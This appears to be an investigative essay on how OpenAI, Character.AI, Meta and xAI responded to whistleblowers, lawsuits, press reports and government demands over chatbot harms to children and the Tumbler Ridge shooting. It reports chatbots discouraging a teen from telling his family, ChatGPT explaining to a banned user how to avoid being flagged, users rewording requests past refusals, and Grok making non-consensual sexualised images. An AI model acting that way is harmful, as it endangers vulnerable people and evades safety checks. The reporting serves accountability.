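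The federal bill would cover more people than SB 53 and offer stronger remedies. AIWI says the bill would make restrictive secrecy agreements unenforceable against protected reports, let whistleblowers sue in open court instead of private arbitration, and allow double back pay. The bill has bipartisan support, but AIWI says it is still moving through Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

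Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill specifically protects a former employee who takes a warning to a newspaper. Kokotajlo, Adler and Robinson all spoke publicly, so these rules would have given them little protection unless they had also reported to officials.

AIWI credits the 2024 campaign with influencing both SB 53 and the federal bill, though it campaigns for such laws itself and counts Kokotajlo among its supporters. The timing fits, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the federal bill, had written to Altman about the exit agreements in August 2024. But an earlier California bill, SB 1047, already contained whistleblower protections, so the campaign probably strengthened an effort that was already under way.

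### What companies promise their own staff

Company policies can go further than the law, at least on paper. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, expanded in January 2026, prohibits retaliation and says employees may report to government agencies. AIWI objects that some of these protections may be voluntary, and that the policy does not clearly separate investigators from the company's lawyers, personnel department and executives. An employee complaining about an executive might reasonably worry about who would read the complaint.

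The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they state clearly that secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety reports. AIWI gives the results from January 2026:

| Company | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 |
| OpenAI | 7 |
| Google | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | 0 |

A zero means that the company had not published such a protection, though it might still offer one privately. At that time, OpenAI was the only major AI company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. The scores measure written commitments, so they don't show whether an employee who relied on one would be safe.

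### How far to trust people who have left

Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly. A researcher who left OpenAI in early 2024 never saw the monitoring that the company introduced in 2026. This matters less for Robinson, who published at the time of leaving, or for Adler's analysis of Brooks's conversation, which used a transcript from after Adler's departure. It matters most when former employees describe a company's present culture from memory.

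Most employees also see only part of a large company. Robinson isn't a programmer and worked as a link between technical teams and the public. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), the journalist Josh Marshall still finds Robinson's perspective useful, partly because Robinson joined OpenAI as a sceptic about catastrophic risk and became less sure of that view. Marshall also suspects that anyone who spends three years at an AI company will absorb some of its assumptions, including its ideas about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". If so, a former employee could overestimate the technology as easily as exaggerate the company's faults.

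A grievance or a new job could also bias a person's account. Saunders and another signatory of the letter, Daniel Ziegler, later joined Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. Kokotajlo and Adler now help to run organisations that work on AI risk, and alarming news may bring these groups attention. But Kokotajlo was willing to give up most of his family's wealth to stay free to speak, which is hard to explain as self-interest. Former staff who still hold equity also have a financial reason to keep quiet.

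People who leave a company content rarely write essays about it, so public resignations over-represent those who were worried. But the silence of OpenAI's other former employees in 2024 didn't show that they approved of the company, because many of them may have signed the non-disparagement agreement.

The 2024 whistleblowers also gave few details. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times article accompanying the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that it had tested an early version of the model on some Bing users before a joint safety board had reviewed the test. The complaint was therefore largely right, but it took further reporting to establish this. Platformer also noted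 that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories said so little.

A former employee who warns about a model usually can't publish the test results without breaking a confidentiality agreement, and the company can dismiss the warning as one person's opinion. Documents helped Piper avoid this problem. Readers did not have to decide whether Kokotajlo was bitter or out of date, because they could read the 60-day deadline in the documents and see who had signed them.

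The former employee at METR endorsed a way around this. A company would mark its most important safety promises, such as a commitment to pause at a certain level of danger, and let employees anonymously attach public caveats or contradictions to them. The public could then read caveats from people with current knowledge before anyone had to resign.

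## What do journalists and lawsuits get changed?

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents that a former employee could not publish without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Journalists can't force a company to disclose anything, but they can publish a leaked document within days. Since 2024, OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta have all faced lawsuits and press reports about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or discuss suicide with them.

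### OpenAI and the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Adam but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies causing his death. In a November 2025 court filing, it said Adam had broken its terms of use and had been suicidal for years, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

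Some OpenAI staff had seen the general danger much earlier. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the company's technology handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But her tests came two years before ChatGPT existed, so they don't show that anyone knew how GPT-4o would behave over months of conversation with a teenager.

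OpenAI published a statement on the day of the lawsuit. It acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations and said parental controls would come soon. A week later it promised them within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off some features. They can also get an alert if the teenager seems to be planning self-harm.

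OpenAI had already planned part of this work. In June, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, gave colleagues a presentation on making ChatGPT safe for vulnerable users. OpenAI added reminders to take breaks in early August and released the less sycophantic GPT-5 on 7 August. But it does not appear to have publicly promised parental controls before the Raines sued. The lawsuit probably led OpenAI to release them sooner, but the New York Times published a long account of Adam's death the day they filed, so the effects of the lawsuit and the coverage cannot be separated.

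In October 2025, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler got around the new controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he discussed suicide on a teenager's account linked to a parent's, the alert took about 24 hours to reach the parent's account.

Tests of the underlying models gave mixed results on whether GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models 120 prompts about subjects such as suicide and eating disorders, and judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. The Stanford and MIT teams that tested GPT-5 that autumn found it safer than GPT-4o, so the results seem to depend heavily on the prompts and the version tested.

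Age prediction is meant to identify teenagers whose parents never set up the controls, or who lie about their age. The software estimates a user's age from signals such as the times of day they are active, and gives likely minors a more restricted ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for minors can prove their age. OpenAI announced the plan on 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee. It planned to release the feature in December but began on 20 January 2026.

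The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-detection system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults, an error that would give them the adult version. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to build the system, since it needed to tell adults from children before it could allow erotic conversations.

### Character.AI and the Garcia lawsuit

Character.AI restricted children more severely than OpenAI did, but took much longer. Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida on 22 October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She accused it of sexually and emotionally abusing him through its chatbots. Character.AI said it was heartbroken by his death and later argued in court that its chatbots' words were protected speech.

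| Date | What Character.AI did | Type of response |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Described a suicide-prevention pop-up that it had already added; promised safer models for minors and a notice after an hour of use | Mostly a statement |
| 12 December 2024 | Announced a separate, more cautious model for under-18s | Partial restriction |
| 25 March 2025 | Offered parents a weekly e-mail showing time spent and characters used, but not the conversations | Partial restriction |
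| 29 October 2025 | Said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s; limited them to two hours a day in the meantime | Statement and partial restriction |
| 25 November 2025 | Ended open-ended chat for users it identified as under 18 | Ban, dependent on age checks |

Character.AI's separate model for minors did not solve the problem. In September 2025, two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test in which adults used accounts registered to children. The testers recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of conversation, or about 13 an hour, including sexual grooming. Character.AI said the groups had not consulted it. The testers were looking for harm, so an average child would probably have encountered less of it, but a model built for minors should not have failed so often.

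When it announced the ban, Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators, both of which the lawsuits had helped to prompt. In May 2025, a judge had allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. More families sued in September. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companions. The company could also afford the ban, since by its own account under-18s made up less than 10% of its users.

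Users could still evade the ban after it took effect. In December 2025, the CBS programme 60 Minutes reported that its team had easily reached the adult version by lying about their age. When they told a chatbot they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could dismiss it and carry on.

Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the amount is undisclosed. The settlements spared the families a trial, but also meant that no jury would hear what Character.AI's staff had known. Without records of what they knew, nobody outside the company can calculate the time before pressure.

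### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta changed its written rules for chatbots before Reuters published a story about them. On 14 August 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Reuters also reported that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the document, along with the company's chief ethicist. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. A spokesperson, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

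Deleting the passages that Reuters found was a safety measure, because staff used the rules to judge and train the chatbots, but it was a weak one. Editing the rules doesn't retrain a chatbot that has learned to flirt. The Wall Street Journal had already found in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the tests manufactured but restricted such role-play for those accounts. The passages were still in the rules about three months later.

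On 29 August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, and would limit which characters teenagers could use. On 23 January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to all AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant, Meta AI.

No independent test appears to have established whether Meta's rule against romantic conversations works. Evidence on related risks is discouraging. In late 2025, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers planning violence to test ten chatbots, and Meta AI was among the most likely to help. PBS reports that the Cybersafety Research Center audited dozens of safety tools from Meta and other social media companies and found that most fell short. Those tools were for social media, so the audit is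 only indirect evidence about chatbots, but it is a reason to test Meta's new limits before relying on them.

### What Meta's staff had warned about

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, mainly over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. The case also revealed e-mails about chatbots, which Reuters described in January 2026. Two years before that report, Meta's head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, had objected to creating romantic chatbots with under-18 personas for adults, and its global head of safety agreed. In March 2024, an employee wrote that staff had pushed to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, saying it was Mark Zuckerberg's decision.

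Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the documents showed that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage characters for romance. Sinha's objection concerned adults, so it does not prove that staff had warned about every conversation the rules later allowed. The request for parental controls, made about 17 months before the Reuters report, is closer to the eventual problem. Meta did not promise such controls until October 2025.

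At the trial, Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University, testified about internal tests from June 2025 in which a Meta chatbot broke the company's rules in about two-thirds of conversations involving child sexual exploitation. Meta replied that it never released that product because the tests had raised concerns. If so, the results are evidence that its testing worked, but they also show that staff knew how hard it was to make a chatbot safe for children.

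### How the responses compare

The table counts days from each trigger. Reuters contacted Meta before publishing, but the exact date is not public.

| | OpenAI | Character.AI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Garcia lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 |
| First statement | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| First measure | Parental controls, 34 days | Separate model for minors, 51 days | Rules edited before publication; new limits announced after 15 days |
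| Broadest restriction | Age prediction, 147 days | Ban on open-ended chat, 399 days | Suspension of AI characters for teenagers, announced after 162 days |
| Lasting fix | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Meta acted fastest on the change that was easiest to make. A company can delete a paragraph in an afternoon, but barring a tenth of its users takes engineering work and loses customers. The comparison is also a little unfair to Character.AI, which was the first of the three to face such a lawsuit. By August 2025, OpenAI and Meta could see what had happened to Character.AI, and politicians were already paying attention.

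The strongest measures at all three companies depend on identifying which users are children. Even a complete ban will not protect a 14-year-old who can pass as an adult. Independent researchers could test this by using teenagers' accounts and recording how many the system restricts, how long that takes, and what the chatbot says to the rest.

### Why slow cases still matter

Garcia needed seven months to get past the first attempt to dismiss her case, and New Mexico waited more than two years for a verdict. A product can change several times in that period, so a court order is a poor way to stop ongoing harm.

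Lawsuits can also reveal information before they are resolved. Once a case survives the early motions, each side can demand relevant documents and question witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, produced the chatbot e-mails in New Mexico. A company can't know at the start what discovery will reveal, and the documents can then help other plaintiffs, journalists and legislators.

Penalties can also grow quickly when a law counts each violation. In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found Meta liable for 75,000 violations of New Mexico's consumer protection law:

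75,000 × $5,000 = $375 million.

Education Week (2026) reports that the jury found Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. Meta says it works to keep people safe and has been transparent about the difficulties. In May, a judge sitting without a jury heard a second trial on whether Meta had created a public nuisance (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). On 6 August, the judge found that Meta had created one and ordered the company to pay for a fund to reduce the harm (Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026).

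The judge also ordered new protections, including a ban on romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). Meta had voluntarily adopted a similar rule a year earlier, but it could drop a voluntary rule whenever it wanted. PBS reports that the order covers only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline, and that Meta plans to appeal.

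Three weeks later, Meta settled with most other states, less than ten days into a trial in Oakland, California. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion, of which $12 billion is guaranteed. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, said the settlement proved that "the prospect of paying real money works". Julie Scelfo, founder of Mothers Against Media Addiction, called the sum inadequate and noted that it was about 1% of Meta's market value.

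The settlement changes Meta's social media products, for example by limiting teenagers' use at night. But New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, pointed out that it lacks his state's ban on romantic chatbots. A company can pay a very large sum over harm to children and still decide mostly for itself how to handle the chatbot risk.

It does, however, provide for an independent auditor, who will have access to Meta's staff, systems and internal documents and can report concerns directly to the states. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified at the trial, wants independent measurement of the harm that young people experience. The auditor could make that easier, but the public may never see the results, because the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential.

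### Insurance

Companies usually insure themselves against lawsuits, so the risk of a large judgment can affect their costs well before a verdict. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. If insurers refuse to cover a chatbot, its developer has to keep more money in reserve or accept that one large judgment could ruin it. Insurers could also require safety tests as a condition of cover, much as fire insurers require sprinklers, although there is little public evidence that such conditions have changed any chatbot.

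What a company's staff knew about a risk can affect whether its insurance covers a lawsuit. In Delaware, Meta's insurers won a ruling that they did not have to fund its defence in the social media cases, because the plaintiffs alleged deliberate conduct and the policies covered accidents. A company that ignores a written warning may therefore lose its insurance cover in addition to losing the lawsuit.

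### How lawsuits discourage written warnings

If an employee warns in writing that a chatbot will hurt children, the warning may become the most damaging evidence in a future trial. Proof that managers knew of a danger can lead to a finding that they deliberately disregarded it, rather than that the harm was an accident. In many US states, that finding allows a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation.

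Lawyers may respond by asking staff to raise concerns by phone, to copy a lawyer on messages so that they might count as confidential legal advice, or to stop researching questions whose answers could be embarrassing. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not keep certain documents secret. The judge found evidence that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or alter findings about teenagers' mental health to limit liability. Meta said that these were routine discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

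The risk also becomes harder to manage inside the company when employees discuss it by phone instead of in writing, or when nobody researches it. An engineer who joins a year later can't look up what colleagues said, and a safety committee has less evidence to consider.

Repairs can also become evidence. US federal courts don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove negligence, since that would punish companies for fixing things. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that it doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, where the plaintiff only has to show that a product was defective. The Raines make such a claim, so their lawyers could argue that the parental controls of September 2025 show that OpenAI could have offered a safer product in April. OpenAI released the controls anyway, so the risk of creating evidence evidently did not outweigh the pressure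 to act.

Avoiding written records carries legal risks too. A jury can decide that a company should have known about a danger, and a judge can punish it for destroying documents once it expects a lawsuit. Good records can also help a defendant. Meta's helped it argue that bad test results had led it to hold a product back. A company is in the worst position when it has a written warning and no written reason for ignoring it. That gives a well-advised company an incentive to answer its staff properly, but one that is nervous about lawsuits may find it simpler to discourage staff from putting warnings in writing.

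### The cases in December 2026

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents, and collected children's data without proper consent. They cite whistleblowers to argue that the company should have known of the dangers, so former employees' warnings may matter more in court than they did when they were made. Florida had already sued in June. These cases are separate from California's lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

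Courts in California are handling many of the private lawsuits together. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, filed several more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. No jury appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT was responsible for a death.

Meta's settlement with the states still needs court approval and does not resolve claims by individuals and school districts. Fortune (2026) reports that in a separate Los Angeles case, a jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing products that contributed to a girl's mental health problems, and set Meta's damages at $4.2 million. That case concerned social media, but a similar argument about negligent design could apply to a chatbot.

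Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal costs.

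Character.AI's bankruptcy put its ban on open-ended chat for minors in doubt. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General, 2026) reports that a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. Because the families had settled privately, no public court order required the ban.

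The sale also created a new risk for the same children. Character.AI planned to sell the data of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data included private chats and the risk scores the company had given to flagged users. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general objected. They announced their opposition on 24 November, and eight days later the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that no under-18 accounts or associated data would go to the buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had bid more than $32 million.

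The company does not say whether the objection caused this, but the timing makes it likely. It says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety standards, but the states argue that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that their laws on companion chatbots require. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

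## What happens when a government demands a change?

Governments can put pressure on a company without winning a case in court. Canadian ministers did so in February 2026, after OpenAI confirmed that it had banned a user from ChatGPT who later committed a mass shooting, and that it had not told the police about the ban. A month earlier, regulators in several countries had confronted X and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, because people were using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real people. In both cases the companies announced changes within days, but it is much less clear how well the changes worked.

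### The account OpenAI banned

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user in British Columbia who had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the user's account or messages to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police. Summaries of its report differ on who made the final decision. The Decoder says management decided against a referral, while Fortune (2026) says the staff debated the matter and decided against one. The difference matters because several lawsuits now accuse OpenAI's leaders of overruling their own experts.

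On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

### Three weeks of pressure

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February | OpenAI staff meet a British Columbia official to discuss opening a Canadian office, an appointment made before the shooting |
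| After police name the shooter | OpenAI finds that she had a second ChatGPT account and gives it to the police |
| 20 February | OpenAI confirms press reports that it banned her first account in June without telling the police |
| 24 February | Four federal ministers question OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa and come away "disappointed" |
| 25 February | Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, says he will let OpenAI report on its plans before ministers turn to legislation |
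| 26 February | OpenAI sends Solomon a letter with four sets of commitments |
| 4 March | Sam Altman makes further commitments in a video call with Solomon |

Solomon told reporters that OpenAI had presented no "concrete changes" at the meeting on the 24th. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, Justice Minister Sean Fraser threatened new legislation unless the company changed its approach quickly. OpenAI's letter arrived two days after the meeting.

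In the letter, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, promised to set up the direct contacts with Canadian police that the ministers had requested. O'Leary also said the company would keep strengthening its referral criteria, direct distressed users to local helplines and get better at spotting banned users who return.

If the press report of 20 February counts as the start of the pressure, the pressure began between 235 and 264 days after OpenAI banned the account, depending on which day in June the ban took place. OpenAI made its first written promises six days after the report. It has not said when any of the promised changes took effect, so the time from the report to the first change is unknown.

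### The old threshold and the looser one

In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if its reviewers found "credible and imminent planning" of violence. A threat is credible if the person seems to mean it and could carry it out, and imminent if it may happen soon. The test also required planning, so someone could write about shooting people for days without meeting it if the messages showed no sign of a plan.

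O'Leary told the ministers that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible. Reviewers now recognise that a dangerous user may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help judge difficult cases. She wrote that, under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June.

The public wording barely reflects this change. In February, a spokesperson said the account had not met the threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In April, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". These phrases are almost the same, so the change must be in what evidence reviewers accept. Outsiders could check this by giving OpenAI's reviewers a set of invented conversations and comparing their decisions under the old and new instructions.

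### When OpenAI changed its criteria

O'Leary said OpenAI loosened the criteria "several months ago". Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer repeated questions about exactly when it made the change.

If OpenAI loosened its criteria before the Canadian ministers made their demands, for example in November 2025, those demands did not cause the change. In that case, the ministers obtained the police contacts and some promises of further work, but the most important change was already in place. Other pressure might have contributed to that change, because families had been suing the company since August over ChatGPT's treatment of distressed users.

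If OpenAI adopted the criteria early, it had grounds to refer the June account but apparently did not apply them to users it had already banned. Had it reviewed old cases before February, it might have referred the account to the police in time. A dated copy of the criteria would show whether OpenAI had that opportunity.

It is also odd that the ministers left the meeting on 24 February complaining of a lack of concrete changes if OpenAI had already made a major one. The company may not have explained the change clearly, or the ministers may have thought it inadequate.

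### What Altman promised, and what followed

Most of the commitments from the call on 4 March repeated those in the letter. But Solomon also asked OpenAI to apply its new criteria to old cases and report any that met them to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). He said Altman had agreed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) describes the request as covering every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year.

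The demand that OpenAI review old cases was probably the most useful of the episode, because a review could identify other dangerous users whom the company had banned and then forgotten. It is also one of the hardest to verify. Solomon said Altman had told him the work was under way, but OpenAI declined to comment on the request. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a company spokesperson did not specifically confirm the promise. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many old cases it reviewed or referred.

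Solomon also asked the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, to examine OpenAI's new procedures. On 10 April he said the institute had gained access to all of the company's "protocols" and was writing a report (Karadeglija, 2026, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*). The institute does not appear to have published the report, so the public has only OpenAI's claim that the new system works better.

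The ministers' demands applied only to OpenAI. In late February, they had not yet asked Google, Meta or Anthropic when those companies would call the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wanted all the companies to follow a single national threshold for calling the police, and he called OpenAI's promises "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

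### The second account and the lawsuits

OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who open new accounts, but it missed this user's second account. The company says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

On 24 September, the American magazine Mother Jones published the first public description of what the two accounts contained. Its reporter, Mark Follman, had read "significant portions" of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises the findings. The user reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why the earlier messages had been flagged and how to avoid being flagged again. It sometimes refused violent requests, but she got past the refusals by repeating or rewording the requests.

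If that account is accurate, looser referral criteria would have solved only part of the problem. Reviewers can apply them only to conversations that the automated system flags, and OpenAI has not said whether it ever flagged the second account. Follman says the company declined to answer any of his questions. In the February letter, OpenAI promised to reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect possible violence, which could help if the software never flagged the second account.

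British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that the company's review team recommended alerting the RCMP and that its leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the complaint reads. No court has tested these claims. Even with a referral, the outcome would have depended on what the police found and did. The authorities are still investigating what mental health support the shooter received and how she got access to weapons.

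The families of seven victims sued in April, and thirty people who were at the school filed their own complaints on 2 September. The central allegation in the new complaints is that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision. Kwon said the investigators report to him and that public relations plays no part in their choices.

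OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A magazine reporter has therefore read conversations that the provincial government asked for and did not get. The lawsuit may give the province the power to demand them. OpenAI wants the courts to dismiss dozens of the earlier claims so that they can go ahead in British Columbia, where it says many of the witnesses and records are.

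### The privacy objection

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks that a lower, mandatory reporting threshold could harm people's privacy. He points out that few people would want Google to monitor their e-mails and report them to the police, and he sees no significant difference between an e-mail and a conversation with a chatbot. The technology commentator Amber Mac disagrees, because chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive. Unlike an e-mail service, a chatbot can reply to a violent fantasy and encourage it.

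Mac's argument is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT says, but a weaker reason to send more users to the police, because looser referral criteria produce more false alarms, just as a more sensitive classifier does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reviewers look at 20,000 accounts a year that mention violence, and 20 of the owners go on to attack someone.

| | Strict criteria | Flexible criteria |
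|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to the police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 5 | 15 |
| Other people referred | 95 | 1,985 |

Under the flexible criteria, the police receive reports about ten more attackers, but also about 1,890 more people who would not have attacked anyone, or 189 for each additional attacker. Some of those people may be unwell and may stop confiding in anyone. A phone call to a relative would harm them much less than a visit from armed officers.

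Giansante argues in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that companies should not set the threshold for reporting users themselves. Canadian banks must report transactions linked to money laundering, and health professionals have duties to report when a patient poses a serious threat, but no clear Canadian law told OpenAI when to report a user. The comparison with banks also suggests a way to ease Geist's concern. Banks send their reports to a specialised financial agency, which decides what to pass on to the police. A similar body for chatbot referrals could screen out many of the false alarms, though it would hold much sensitive information about innocent people.

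### How Grok's image tool led to bans and investigations

In late 2025 and early January 2026, users of X, Musk's social network, found that they could post a photograph of a person and ask Grok to undress that person. According to an analysis by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some of the pictures showed children. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, studied more than 20,000 images made with Grok and judged that about 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

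Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports to European regulators mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a Washington Post report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. There is no public record of when xAI's staff first noticed the undressing requests, so we cannot calculate how long they knew about them before the company came under pressure.

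The table sets the companies' restrictions beside what governments did.

| Date in 2026 | Government action | Response by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, asks X to explain itself by 9 January | Both companies reply on 9 January |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | – |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | – |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | – |
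| 14 January | California announces an investigation | X says Grok's account will no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that Grok on X won't generate such pictures where they are illegal. By now only paying subscribers can make or edit images |
| 16 January | California orders X and xAI to stop generating non-consensual explicit images | – |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens a formal investigation into X | – |

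The limit to paying subscribers was a weak measure because anyone willing to pay could still make the pictures, though the companies said it would help them hold abusers accountable. The restrictions of 14 January went further and applied to all users. X announced them nine days after Ofcom's first contact and four days after Indonesia's block.

Nobody outside the companies can tell which government caused the change. California announced its investigation earlier the same day, but X had probably been working on the restrictions before then. The two blocks were the only actions that had already reduced the company's user numbers. Public outrage would have put some pressure on X even if no government had acted.

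### Whether the restrictions held

Grok's public account on X stopped producing sexualised pictures in such large numbers. To see what the chatbot would still do, nine Reuters reporters gave it clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports the results.

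| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. One reporter said that the man in the picture had been abused as a child, and Grok still made the images.

The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of improvement. If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the tests don't show how Grok would have handled the most clearly illegal requests. But ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly identical prompts, which suggests that xAI could have blocked them too. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

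Malaysia and the Philippines, which had also blocked Grok, lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. Ofcom called the announcement "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission said it would carefully assess whether the changes were effective. Reuters' results suggest that the Commission was right to be cautious.

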